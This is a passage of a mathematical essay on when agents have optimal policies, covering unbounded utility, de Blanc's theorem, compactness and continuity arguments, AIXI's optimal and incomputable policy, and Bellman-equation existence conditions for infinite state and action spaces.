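This extended version violates independence, one of the axioms behind expected utility. It also implies that, if the future is more likely to be good than bad, even the slightest increase in the chance of survival is better than any finite benefit today. Someone who finds that implausible has a reason to reject either invariant value or the model of the future.

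Wilkinson assumes that every possible future has a finite total. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, point out that the mere possibility of an infinite future also makes expected totals infinite or undefined.

### Agents that consider every computable environment

For some agents, an unbounded utility function is enough to prevent finite expected values. The theoretical agent AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) shows that when such an agent makes a single choice and has a computable utility function, its expected utilities converge if and only if that function is bounded.

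De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that act repeatedly. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability.
- Some computable function gives a positive lower bound on each of these probabilities. For example, the environment that program number i describes might have a probability of at least 2⁻ⁱ.
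- Utility depends only on what the agent perceives.
- Utility has no upper bound, and a program can confirm this: for any number, it can find a finite series of perceptions that guarantees a higher utility.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

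The proof relies on short programs being able to produce enormous numbers. List all programs in order, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. No computable function can stay above B. If one did, a program could look up its own position m in the list and use that function to output a number larger than B(m). But B(m) is by definition at least as large as that program's output, which is a contradiction. So for any computable function f, B(n) is larger than f(n) for infinitely many n.

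Next, we convert each program that outputs a number N into an environment that matches everything the agent has observed so far and then produces perceptions worth at least N, whatever the agent does. Because this conversion is computable, there is a computable function q such that the environments made from the first n programs each have a probability of at least 1/q(n). One of them has a utility of at least B(n), which is larger than q(n) for infinitely many n. Infinitely many environments therefore each add at least 1 (probability times utility) to the expected utility, so it cannot be finite.

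These environments ignore the agent's actions, so every policy has the same problem, including doing nothing. Gathering evidence does not help, because infinitely many such environments always fit the evidence so far.

De Blanc suggests four ways to avoid this problem: a utility function that depends on more than perceptions, one that no program can compute, a smaller set of hypotheses, or a bounded utility function. The last is the simplest. An agent whose rewards never exceed R in absolute value and whose discount factor γ is below 1 already has a bounded utility function, since the absolute value of its return is at most R/(1 − γ).

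### Whether utility should be bounded

A bounded utility function gives every gamble a finite expected utility. Arrow argued in 1970 that rational agents must have bounded utility functions, because otherwise the St Petersburg paradox arises.

The continuity axiom offers some support for requiring every option to have a finite value. It requires some mixture of a sure 1 and the St Petersburg game to be exactly as good as a sure 2. But no mixture is worth 2, because its value is infinite if it includes any chance of the game and 1 otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the standard axioms make utility bounded. This follows only if the agent must rank gambles with infinitely many prizes, since an agent that ranks only gambles with finitely many prizes can satisfy the axioms with an unbounded utility function.

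Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, reply that some coherent preferences need unbounded utility. Their example is Methuselah, who, for any probability p above zero, prefers a chance p of enough extra years of life to a sure dollar. If p is one in a million, those years must have more than a million times the utility of the dollar. Since p can be as small as we like, the utility of a longer life has no upper bound.

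If we capped this utility at a billion times that of the dollar, Methuselah would have to prefer the dollar to a one-in-ten-billion chance of any lifespan, however long. He doesn't have that preference, though it might be a sensible one.

An unbounded utility function does expose an agent to a series of bets devised by McGee. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The agent may accept any of these bets, each of which is void unless the coin first lands tails on one of the tosses shown:

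| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 if tails never comes | 3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 3/2 |
| 2 | 4 if on toss 1 | 9 if on toss 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 10 if on toss 2 | 21 if on toss 3 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 22 if on toss 3 | 45 if on toss 4 | 1/16 |

With each new bet, the loss doubles and then rises by 2, while the gain doubles and then rises by 3. Every bet is favourable, and the expected values add up to 2. But an agent that accepts them all is certain to lose 1. If tails first comes on toss 3, for example, the agent gains 21 from bet 3 and loses 22 on bet 4.

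As in the Pasadena game, the order of addition matters. Each bet after the first adds between 2 and 3 to the expected gains and almost the same amount to the expected losses, so both totals are infinite. Adding the amounts bet by bet gives 2, but adding them toss by toss gives −1.

A bound on utility prevents the loss. Suppose the agent values any gain above 1,000 at 1,000. Judging the bets one at a time, it accepts the first eight but refuses bet 9, which risks a loss of 766 for a gain of 1,533 that counts as 1,000. It refuses all the later bets for the same reason.

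Arntzenius and colleagues think the mistake lies in the agent's reasoning instead. When the agent decides on all the bets at once, it is choosing between complete packages, and a package of infinitely many favourable bets may not be favourable. Accepting the first n bets is worth 2 − 1/2ⁿ, so one more bet always improves a finite package, but accepting all of them is worth −1. Some packages, such as all the odd-numbered bets, have no expected value. If the agent decides on one bet at a time, the outcome also depends on whether it can commit itself to stopping.

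They add that the puzzle does not depend on unbounded utility. One can divide each bet into smaller ones that risk a dollar to gain more than two, and offer each to a different person. People with bounded utility functions can still find their own bets favourable, but the group is certain to lose a dollar.

I think this answers the charge that Methuselah is irrational, but Methuselah still can't use expected utility to rank every gamble. An agent's designer can avoid the problem by capping and discounting its rewards. Someone who wants to represent preferences like Methuselah's must limit the gambles instead, for example with a growth condition. De Blanc's theorem rules out limiting the gambles for an agent that meets the theorem's other assumptions, because such an agent faces gambles without a finite expected utility whatever it does.

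## Testing whether the highest value is reached: compactness and continuity

Finite values do not guarantee a best option, because the values may rise towards a supremum that no option attains. The extreme value theorem is the main tool for ruling this out. Bolzano proved it in the 1830s for continuous functions on an interval, but choice problems need a more general version, in which an upper semicontinuous value function on a nonempty compact set of options has a maximum.

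### The theorem and its proof

A set of options is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to an option in the set. For example, the set of numbers from 0 to 1, including both endpoints, is compact. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … in this set does not converge, but taking every second term gives a subsequence that does. Without the endpoint 1, the set is not compact, because the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … and all its subsequences converge to 1, which is not in the set.

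A value function V is upper semicontinuous if, whenever options x₁, x₂, … converge to an option x and their values converge to L (which may be infinite), V(x) is at least L. This means the value can jump up at the limit but not down. If V is continuous, it can't jump in either direction.

The proof has three steps:

1. Let M be the supremum of the values. Choose options x₁, x₂, … whose values converge to M. If M is finite, the value of xₙ can lie within 1/n of M, and if M is infinite, the value of xₙ can exceed n.
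2. By compactness, some subsequence converges to an option x in the set. The values along the subsequence still converge to M.
3. By upper semicontinuity, V(x) is at least M. Since V(x) is a finite number, M is finite too. No option is worth more than M, so V(x) = M.

*Introduction to Mathematical Analysis I*, a university textbook, uses this argument for sets of real numbers. It also works for sets of policies, once we have decided which policies are close to each other. We can also use the proof to look for reasons a given problem might have no optimum, by taking options whose values approach the supremum, finding what they converge to, and checking whether that limit is available and what its value is.

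### Problems that fail the conditions

Osborne's *Mathematical methods for economic theory* lists simple problems with no solution. If the options are all numbers from 1 upwards and the value of x is 1 − 1/x, the values approach 1 but never reach it. If the options are the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 and the value of x is x itself, there is also no maximum. Both value functions are continuous, but neither set of options is compact.

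A compact set of options can also lack a best option. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, including both endpoints, and each option x has value x, except that option 1 has value 0. The values of the options 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … approach 1, but the options themselves converge to option 1, which has value 0.

Fixing one condition sometimes breaks the other. The agent in the earlier example picks a whole number n and receives n with probability 1/n and 1 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 2 − 1/n. As n grows, the chance of the large prize vanishes, so the gambles approach a sure payment of 1. Adding that payment to the options makes the set compact, but expected payoff is not continuous there, because the sure payment is worth 1 while the gambles approaching it are worth almost 2. There is therefore still no best option.

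Neither compactness nor continuity is necessary for a best option to exist. If x can be any real number and is worth 1/(1 + x²), the best option is 0, although the set of real numbers is not compact. If we change the example with the drop at 1 so that the option 1/2 is worth 2, that option is best despite the drop.

A weaker requirement covers many such cases. A best option exists if, for some option a, the options at least as good as a form a compact set on which the value is upper semicontinuous. Everything outside this set is worse than a, so the best option inside it is the best overall. For example, with the value 1/(1 + x²), the option a = 1 has value 1/2, and the options at least as good are the numbers from −1 to 1, which form a compact set.

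Both conditions also depend on which options count as close, which the decision problem doesn't specify. If we treat any two different options as far apart, every value function is continuous, but no infinite set is compact. Whenever a best option exists, both conditions hold under some notion of closeness. For example, we can let every sequence converge to the best option, and to any other option only if the sequence eventually stays there. We have to know the best option to define closeness this way, so this doesn't help us find it, but it means that failing the test under one notion of closeness never proves that there is no maximum.

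A version of the theorem applies to agents that cannot compare all their options. Suppose the ranking is transitive and, for every option, the set of options at least as good as it contains all its limits. Then every nonempty compact set has a maximal option, meaning one that no other option beats. *Transfer Method for Characterizing the Existence of Maximal Elements of Binary Relations* (Tian and Zhou, 1992) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a maximal option to exist in compact and noncompact sets.

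### Always better one step later

Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which only continuity fails. At each step, an agent can wait or act. If it first acts at step t, it receives an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t, and acting again brings no further reward. The agent therefore receives 0 if it first acts at step 1, 1/2 at step 2, and 0.99 at step 100. If it never acts, it receives 0.

The environment gives the agent no information that could change its plans, so choosing a deterministic policy amounts to choosing when to act first, if ever. The supremum of the values is 1, because the agent can exceed any value below 1 by waiting long enough before it acts. No policy attains this supremum, not even a randomised one. For every ε > 0, however, acting first at any step t with 1/t ≤ ε is ε-optimal.

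If we count two policies as close when they agree for a long time, the set of policies is compact, because every sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy in the set. If one policy appears infinitely often, its appearances form such a subsequence. Otherwise, we can pick a subsequence in which the agent acts later and later. A policy that acts at step 1,000 agrees with "never act" for 999 steps, so this subsequence converges to "never act", which is also one of the agent's options.

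What fails is the value at this limit. The values of the policies approach 1, but the limit policy is worth 0.

The same fault appears under Wyeth and Hutter's definition of continuity. The utility is continuous at an infinite history if the infimum and supremum of the utilities of all histories that share its first n steps both converge to that history's own utility as n grows. For the history in which the agent waits forever, the infimum is 0 and the supremum is 1 for every n. Waiting forever has utility 0, so the supremum does not converge to it, and the utility is not upper semicontinuous at that history.

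A reward of 1 for never acting would make never acting optimal. A reward of 0.99 would not help, because acting at step 101 would be better. A deadline would also create an optimum. If the agent had to act by step 100 or get nothing, acting at step 100 would be optimal.

The target requirement rules out the limit policy for the agent that keeps putting off the trip to its target, so its set of policies is not compact. Its value does not drop at the limit. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, by contrast, the limit policy is available, but the agent gains nothing from it.

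A discontinuous utility can still have a maximum. Suppose an agent gets 1 if it acts infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Any finite opening of a history can be followed by infinitely many actions or by only finitely many, so this utility is discontinuous at every history. But an agent that acts at every step gets 1, which is the maximum.

### Why finite choices and summable discounting suffice

In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) use the extreme value theorem to prove that a large class of agents has an optimal policy. At each step, the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations. The history and the chosen action determine each reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The environment may be random and may respond to the entire past. Step t has a discount weight d_t, and the weights are summable, meaning that their sum is finite.

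The distance between two policies is e^(−T), where T is the first step at which they choose differently after some history. If they never differ, the distance is zero. Policies that first differ at step 3 are about 0.05 apart, and those that first differ at step 10 are about 0.00005 apart.

With this distance, the set of policies is compact, mainly because there are only finitely many ways a policy can act over any fixed number of steps. With two actions and two observations, for example, there is 1 possible history at step 1, 4 at step 2 and 16 at step 3. A policy picks one of two actions for each of these 21 histories, so there are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, ways it can act over the first three steps.

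Now take any infinite sequence of policies. Since there are finitely many ways to settle step 1, infinitely many policies in the sequence agree there. Keep those and discard the rest. Infinitely many of the remaining policies also agree on step 2, so keep those, and continue in this way. Pick one policy from each round, always moving forward in the original sequence. The policies we pick agree with each other for longer and longer, so they converge to the policy made up of their shared choices. (With infinitely many actions this can fail at step 1, because every policy in the sequence might begin differently.)

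The value is also continuous. If two policies agree for the first k steps, they produce the same histories with the same probabilities up to that point and earn the same expected rewards. After that, the gap between their expected rewards at any step is at most 1. Their values therefore differ by at most

d_{k+1} + d_{k+2} + d_{k+3} + …,

which shrinks to zero as k grows because the weights have a finite total. By the extreme value theorem, some policy is optimal. Lattimore and Hutter consider only deterministic policies, but randomising could not do better.

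Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, state the bound as a share of the total weight. With ordinary discounting, a share of γᵏ remains after k steps. Two policies are therefore guaranteed to differ in value by less than 1% of the largest possible value if they agree for the first 44 steps when γ = 0.9, or the first 459 steps when γ = 0.99.

The weights need not shrink by a constant factor. Weights of 1/t² at step t have a finite total, as do weights of 1 up to a fixed final step and 0 afterwards. Hyperbolic discounting, which economists use to describe how people treat delays, can have the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on. These add up to infinity, so the bound above does not limit how much two policies can differ.

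### A condition on all policies at once

To include hyperbolic discounting and no discounting at all, Lattimore and Hutter need another condition that makes the distant future unimportant. Such a condition is easy to get wrong, as their earlier preprint shows. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) assumes that, for each policy, the expected value still to come after t steps converges to zero as t grows, and then states that an optimal policy exists.

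Wyeth and Hutter's example is a counterexample to that statement. Under the policy "act at step 1,000", the value still to come is 0.999 until the agent acts and 0 from then on. Under "never act", it is always 0. It tends to 0 under every other policy too, so the condition holds. The example has finitely many actions and observations and rewards between 0 and 1, as the preprint requires, but it has no optimal policy.

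The mistake is in the appendix's proof that the value is continuous. The proof takes two policies that agree up to step t and bounds the difference in their values by the reward each has yet to earn. It then lets t grow and uses the assumption to conclude that both remaining rewards go to zero. This is correct for two fixed policies. But proving continuity at "never act" requires comparing it with policies that agree with it for longer and longer, so the second policy changes with t. The policy that acts at step t still has 1 − 1/t to earn when it reaches that step, and this amount approaches 1 as t grows.

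Lattimore and Hutter correct the assumption in the journal version. They require that the supremum, over all policies, of the expected value still to come after t steps converges to zero as t grows. In the delay example this supremum is 1 for every t, because at any time there are policies that plan to act much later. The example therefore fails the corrected condition, and the revised proof of continuity works.

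This correction makes no difference when the weights are summable, because no policy can then earn more after t steps than the sum of the remaining weights, and this bound is the same for all policies.

Without the uniform condition, an agent may not even have a nearly optimal policy. Suppose an undiscounted agent can wait for any number of steps n and then earn 1 at each of the next n steps, for a return of n. If it waits forever, it earns nothing. Every policy has a finite return and satisfies the preprint's condition, but the returns have no upper bound.

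The corrected condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the agent received a reward of 1 the first time it acted, regardless of the step, the supremum would still be 1 for every t and the condition would fail. But acting immediately would be optimal.

### How discounting limits the delay

Lattimore and Hutter also analyse a discounted version of the delay problem. An agent that waits t steps before acting gets a reward of (t + 1)/(t + 2), so acting immediately pays 1/2, waiting one step pays 2/3, and so on. With discounting, waiting t steps is worth

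γᵗ(t + 1)/(t + 2).

| Steps of waiting | Value with γ = 0.9 | Value with γ = 0.99 | Value without discounting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.660 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.608 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.776 | 0.800 |
| 8 | 0.387 | 0.830 | 0.900 |
| 9 | 0.352 | 0.830 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.362 | 0.990 |
| Never acts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both discounted columns, the values eventually fall towards 0, which is also the value of never acting. The value is therefore continuous at the limit, so the extreme value theorem applies. In the undiscounted column, the values rise towards 1, but the value of never acting is 0.

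The best delay is 2 steps when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.99, delays of 8 and 9 steps are exactly equally good. To see why, compare waiting t steps with waiting one more. The extra step is worthwhile if

γ(t + 2)/(t + 3) > (t + 1)/(t + 2).

Multiplying out gives γ(t + 2)² > (t + 1)(t + 3). The right-hand side equals (t + 2)² − 1, so the condition becomes

t + 2 < 1/√(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 3.16, so the agent should wait at t = 0 and t = 1, then act at t = 2. For γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is exactly 10, so the agent should wait through t = 7. At t = 8, waiting one more step makes no difference. If γ is below 0.75, the agent should act immediately.

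As γ approaches 1, the best delay grows without limit. It is 98 or 99 steps for γ = 0.9999, and 998 or 999 steps for γ = 0.999999. The value of the best policy approaches 1, but the policies themselves converge to "never act", which has value 0. So we can't always find an optimal policy for an undiscounted agent by solving the discounted problem and letting γ approach 1. These calculations assume that the agent sticks to its plan. An agent that only ever looks two steps ahead would postpone acting forever.

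### Existence of an optimal policy for AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, maximises its expected return under a weighted mixture of all the environments it considers. The mixture behaves like a single environment, so no new existence theorem is needed. Lattimore and Hutter's bound on the difference between two policies depends only on the discount weights and the range of the rewards, so it holds for the mixture too. As Leike and Hutter note, AIXI therefore has an optimal policy if it has finitely many actions and percepts (observations together with rewards), bounded rewards and summable discount weights.

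These conditions also keep AIXI's utility bounded, so de Blanc's theorem does not apply.

The existence result of Wyeth and Hutter for continuous utility functions also combines compactness with continuity. The argument takes two steps.

First, for any ε above zero, there is a number n such that histories that agree for n steps differ in utility by at most ε. Suppose there were no such n. Then for every n we could find two histories that agree for n steps but differ in utility by more than ε. The set of histories is compact, so some subsequence of these pairs would converge, with both members approaching the same history. By continuity, both utilities would approach the utility of that history, so they could not stay more than ε apart.

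Second, if two policies agree for n steps, they give every opening of n steps the same probability. After any such opening, the utilities of all continuations lie within ε of each other, so the two policies' expected utilities differ by at most ε. Expected utility is therefore continuous on a compact set of policies, so some policy maximises it.

Any utility that depends only on a fixed number of steps is continuous. An example is a preference for making different choices in two successive states. If histories can also end, continuity requires a very long finite history to have nearly the same utility as the endless histories that begin the same way.

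Hutter's original definition of AIXI's value counts rewards only in histories that never end. This value can be discontinuous, so showing that it reaches a maximum relies on upper semicontinuity. Suppose an agent receives a reward at step 1 and can press a button at any later step to end the interaction. Pressing the button has value 0 however late the agent does it, but never pressing it has positive value. As the press is delayed further, the policies converge to never pressing, where the value jumps upwards, so it is not continuous, but it is upper semicontinuous.

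The same holds for other environments. The chance of surviving forever is the infimum, over all n, of the chance of surviving n steps. That chance depends only on the policy's first n steps, so for each n, the chances of policies that converge to a limit eventually match the limit's. The limit's chance of surviving forever is therefore at least the limit superior of theirs. A similar argument covers discounted rewards between 0 and 1.

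The original definition has odd consequences. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the interaction, and another gives 0.01 and then zero reward forever, the optimal policy chooses the second. Leike and Hutter (2015) use a similar example in *On the Computability of AIXI* and recommend counting all the rewards the agent receives.

An optimal policy for the mixture may also do badly in the real environment. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that gives a large weight to an environment in which an agent that deviates from a chosen computable policy gets zero reward forever. With values between 0 and 1, they can set the weights so that any deviation has a value below 0.1. AIXI then follows the chosen policy as long as that policy's expected value under the prior stays above 0.1, even if the policy is poor.

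### An optimal policy that no program can follow

The existence proof does not give a way to calculate AIXI's policy. The selection argument repeatedly keeps a group that contains infinitely many policies, but it includes no method for recognising such a group.

Leike and Hutter prove that no computable policy is optimal for AIXI. Suppose one were. We could then write a program for an environment that predicts the agent's actions. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows the policy, and 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. Since this environment is computable, AIXI assigns it a positive weight w.

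In this environment, the agent follows its policy and receives a reward of 0 at every step. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so its estimate of the value of continuing eventually falls below w. But everything it has observed fits the environment that rewards deviation, so the value of deviating is at least w. Deviating is then better than following the supposedly optimal policy, which is a contradiction.

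A weaker requirement is that a program can approximate the policy by revising each answer until it settles on the correct one, even though nobody can tell when that has happened. Leike and Hutter call such a policy limit computable, and show that AIXI by default does not meet even this requirement.

Ties are one reason. If two actions are worth 0.5 and 0.501, close enough approximations will show which is better. If both are worth exactly 0.5, the approximations may keep changing order, so the program may never settle on an action. Either action would be optimal, but detecting the tie is harder than choosing between them. An agent that accepts any policy within ε of the optimum avoids this problem because it can ignore small differences. Leike and Hutter prove that such a version of AIXI is limit computable, provided that it counts all the rewards it receives and not only those in endless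 histories.

The problem is much easier if the agent knows its environment. If that environment is computable and certain never to end, and the discount weights are computable, an ordinary program can compute an ε-optimal policy. The program can ignore everything beyond the point where the remaining weights are too small to matter, which leaves a finite problem to solve.

The difference between an optimal policy existing and being able to compute it is clearest for an agent that lives for a fixed number of steps. Only finitely many policies differ during its lifetime, so one of them is optimal, and some program stores that policy as a finite table. But for AIXI, no single program can take the lifetime's length as input and always produce the right table.

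## Handling infinitely many states and actions

The proof that the set of policies is compact assumed finitely many actions at every step. But an agent has infinitely many if it can set any price in a continuous range or name any whole number. Such an agent may have no best action even if it acts only once. If it acts repeatedly, it needs a best action in every state it might reach.

### One choice from a continuum

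An agent that can choose any number a strictly between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a has no best action. Suppose instead that it can choose any real number a and receives a reward of −(a − 3)². Then 3 is the only best action, since its reward is 0 and every other action's reward is negative. The extreme value theorem does not apply directly to this second example because the set of real numbers is not compact.

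Most theorems about infinite action sets concern agents that minimise cost. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so these agents need a lower semicontinuous cost, meaning one that may drop suddenly at a limit but never jump up. *MDPs with Setwise Continuous Transition Probabilities* (Feinberg and Kasyanov, 2020) calls a cost function inf-compact if, for every number λ, the options that cost at most λ form a compact set. The cost (a − 3)² is inf-compact. For example, the options that cost at most 4 are the numbers from 1 to 5, inclusive. A reward equal to a, where a lies strictly between 0 and 1, fails the test because the options worth at least 1/2 get arbitrarily close to 1 without including it.

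When options are discrete, only finite sets of them are compact. A cost function on the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … is therefore inf-compact if, for every λ, only finitely many numbers have a cost of at most λ. For example, c(n) = n is inf-compact, but c(n) = 1/n, which has no minimum, is not, because every number has a cost of at most 1.

An inf-compact cost has a minimum whenever some option has a finite cost. The options at least as good as that one form a compact set, and an inf-compact cost is always lower semicontinuous, so the cost meets the weaker requirement used earlier for the value 1/(1 + x²).

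For a single choice, the sets need to be compact only for values of λ close to the lowest cost. The definition covers every λ because an agent that acts repeatedly must add future costs to the present one. Suppose action a, which can be any real number, costs a²/(1 + a²) now. This cost is not inf-compact, because every action costs less than 1, but it still has a minimum at a = 0. If action a also leads to a later cost of 2/(1 + a²), the total is 1 + 1/(1 + a²), which approaches 1 as a grows but never reaches it, so no action is best. Adding a later cost can't remove the minimum of an inf-compact cost in this way, as long as the later cost is lower semicontinuous and never negative. Every action with a total cost of at most λ then has a present cost of at most λ, so these actions still lie in a compact set.

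### The Bellman equation

An endless discounted problem has no last step from which to start backward induction, but it looks the same after one step as it did at the start. The best achievable value V* therefore satisfies the Bellman equation,

V*(s) = sup over a of { r(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)] },

where "sup" is the supremum and s′ is the next state.

No policy can be worth more than the right-hand side, for the same reason as in backward induction. Conversely, the agent can take an action within ε of the supremum and then follow a policy within ε of V* from whatever state it reaches. This earns at least the right-hand side minus ε + γε, and ε can be as small as we like. (With a continuum of states, combining the plans for different next states into a single policy takes some care.)

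To check whether any other function satisfies the equation, let Tv be the function obtained by putting v in place of V* on the right-hand side. A solution is a function with Tv = v. Suppose that rewards are bounded and that two bounded functions v and w differ by at most d in every state. For each action, replacing v by w changes the expression in braces by at most γd. The supremum over actions therefore changes by at most γd, and this is the difference between Tv and Tw. T is thus a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two functions by at most a fixed factor below 1.

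If two bounded functions v and w both solve the equation, applying T leaves the largest difference between them unchanged. But T also shrinks that difference to at most γ times its size, so the difference must be zero. The equation therefore has at most one bounded solution.

Value iteration finds V* by starting from any bounded function and applying T repeatedly. Each change is at most γ times the size of the previous one, so the functions converge, and T leaves the limit unchanged. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a starting guess of 0, value iteration comes within 0.01 of V* after 66 rounds.

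The limit must also belong to the set of functions under consideration. Rawat gives the example of halving numbers above 0 and up to 1. Halving is a contraction, but it leaves no number in the set unchanged, because repeated halving leads to 0, which is outside the set. The set of bounded functions always contains the limit.

### A value function that no policy attains

Suppose an environment has one state, and at every step the agent chooses a number a strictly between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman equation is V* = 1 + 0.9V*, whose only solution is 10. Value iteration converges to 10 whether it starts from 0 (1, 1.9, 2.71, …) or from 20 (19, 18.1, 17.29, …). But every reward is below 1, so every policy has a value below 10 and none is optimal.

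The contraction argument shows that V* is the only solution, but not that any policy has this value. As Ye (2026) explains in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, an optimal policy exists if some action reaches the supremum in every state. Let f be a policy that picks such an action everywhere. Then V* also solves the equation for following f,

v(s) = r(s, f(s)) + γE[v(s′)].

By the same contraction argument, this equation also has only one bounded solution, which is the value of f. So the value of f is V*.

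If no action reaches the supremum, at every step the agent can choose an action that falls short of it by at most δ. The resulting value is at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ) below V*. In the example, always choosing 0.99 falls short by 0.01 at each step and gives a value of 9.9.

*Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* (2026) separates three results for a controller that cannot see the exact state. Contraction gives a unique value function. The existence of nearly optimal policies further requires that the controller can select nearly best actions in a measurable way. The proof that an optimal policy exists also assumes a compact action space and continuity conditions.

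The same problem arises in the control of physical systems. Dorobantu, Azizzadenesheli and Yue (2022) discuss an agent at position s that can choose any real number a. It moves by tanh(a), which lies strictly between −1 and 1, and receives a reward of −s² − tanh(a)². Their conditions for an optimal policy do not hold in this example because the set of actions is not compact and the rewards are unbounded.

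With γ = 0.9, no policy is optimal from position 10. The agent can improve any plan by moving a tiny distance d further towards 0 on the first step and correcting for this on the second, so that all later positions stay the same. Being closer to 0 for one step reduces the total penalty by at least 16d, while the changed moves add less than 4d to it. No action moves the agent a full unit, so a slightly larger first move is always available.

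Dorobantu and colleagues restrict the actions to the numbers from −1 to 1 and replace the reward with a bounded one. With these changes, an optimal policy exists. They point out that compact action sets are reasonable for physical systems because forces, voltages and currents are limited.

### Conditions for an optimal policy

Feinberg and Kasyanov do not require compact action sets. Their theorem applies to discounted problems under three main conditions:

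- Costs have a lower bound.
- In each state, the cost is inf-compact as a function of the action.
- In each state, the transition probabilities are setwise continuous in the action. This means that the chance of landing in any given set of states never jumps as the action changes gradually.

The Bellman equation then holds with a minimum instead of an infimum, and the best actions form a nonempty compact set in each state where the optimal cost is finite. A stationary policy is optimal if and only if it picks a best action in every state, and at least one such policy exists.

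The proof can treat all costs as non-negative, because adding a constant to every cost changes the discounted total of every policy by the same amount. Feinberg and Kasyanov calculate the lowest cost over one step, then two steps, and so on. Each calculation adds a non-negative later cost to an inf-compact present cost, so a best action exists each time. These finite-horizon costs rise towards the optimal cost of the infinite-horizon problem, and the same reasoning then gives a best action for that problem.

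This argument does not use contraction, so the costs need no upper bound. The theorem also covers undiscounted problems if no cost is negative. The undiscounted agent that can always gain by acting one step later is not a counterexample, because its positive reward is a negative cost, which the theorem excludes.

### How actions affect the next state

Suppose an agent starts at position 0 and can walk any distance from 0 to 1 towards a cliff edge at position 1. If it stops at a position x below 1, its penalty is its distance from the edge, 1 − x. If it reaches the edge, it falls and its penalty is 1. The penalty is 0.1 for walking 0.9 and 0.01 for walking 0.99, but it is 1 for walking 1, so there is no best distance even though the set of distances is compact.

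The transitions in this example are not setwise continuous, because the chance of falling jumps from 0 to 1 when the agent walks the full distance. If the agent instead lands within 0.1 of its target, with all errors equally likely, the chance of falling rises gradually. The transitions are then setwise continuous, and a best target exists. It is 0.9, with an expected cost of 0.1.

Without the random error, the transitions are still weakly continuous, meaning that small changes in the state and action cause only small changes in the expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state. Transitions that are setwise continuous in the action are also weakly continuous in the action, but the converse is false.

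Weak continuity is a weaker condition on the transitions than setwise continuity, so the costs must meet a stricter one. They have to be lower semicontinuous in the state and action together, whereas setwise continuity allows them to jump arbitrarily from one state to the next. If the agent could stand safely on the edge at no cost, the cost would be lower semicontinuous in the position, and walking exactly 1 would be best.

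A cost that is inf-compact in each state separately does not guarantee that a best plan exists. Suppose an agent first chooses a position x from 0 to 1, at a cost of x. It then chooses a number a of at least 0, at a cost equal to the distance between a and 1/x, or 1 + a if x = 0. Each position has a best second action, which costs 0 if x is above 0 and 1 if x is 0. The lowest total cost therefore approaches 0 as x shrinks but is 1 at x = 0 (or γ with discounting), so no plan is best. This happens because the best second action, 1/x, grows without limit as x approaches 0.

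Feinberg (2025), in *On Pioneering Works of Albert Shiryaev on Markov Decision Processes*, recounts how an example by Luque-Vásquez and Hernández-Lerma exposed this problem, which Feinberg and co-authors solved with a condition called K-inf-compactness. It requires that, for every compact set of states and every λ, the state–action pairs that start in that set and have cost at most λ form a compact set. The cost |s − a| meets this condition, although it is not inf-compact as a function of s and a together, because every pair with s = a has cost 0, however large s is.

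*Optimality Conditions for Inventory Control* (Feinberg, 2016) states the theorem that a discounted problem has a stationary optimal policy if its costs are K-inf-compact and bounded below and its transitions are weakly continuous. If no cost is negative, a planner can also approximate the infinite-horizon problem with longer and longer finite ones. In any state with a finite optimal cost, the optimal first actions for these finite problems have at least one limit point, and every such limit point is an optimal first action for the infinite-horizon problem.

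Some earlier existence proofs rely on strong assumptions about transitions and weak ones about costs, while others do the reverse. Gupta and Mahajan prove that an optimum exists under conditions between these two.

### Selecting a best action in every state

With a continuum of states, picking a best action in each state may not produce a usable policy. A policy's value is an average over possible trajectories, so the policy must be measurable, meaning that the chance it picks an action from a given set is well defined.

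Suppose the state is a random number between 0 and 1, and two actions are equally good in every state. Some sets of numbers between 0 and 1 have no well-defined length. If the agent takes action 1 on such a set and action 2 elsewhere, each choice is optimal on its own, but the probability of taking action 1 is undefined. The agent can avoid this by always taking action 1. If the best action differs from state to state, we must prove that a measurable choice exists.

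Feinberg and Kasyanov prove a selection theorem that gives conditions under which some measurable policy picks a best action in every state where the minimum total cost is finite. The total cost, present and future, must be a Borel-measurable function of the state and action, and must be inf-compact in the action. (Borel sets are those built from simple sets, such as intervals, by countably many standard operations.) With only finitely or countably many states, every rule for choosing actions is measurable, so measurability needs no separate check.

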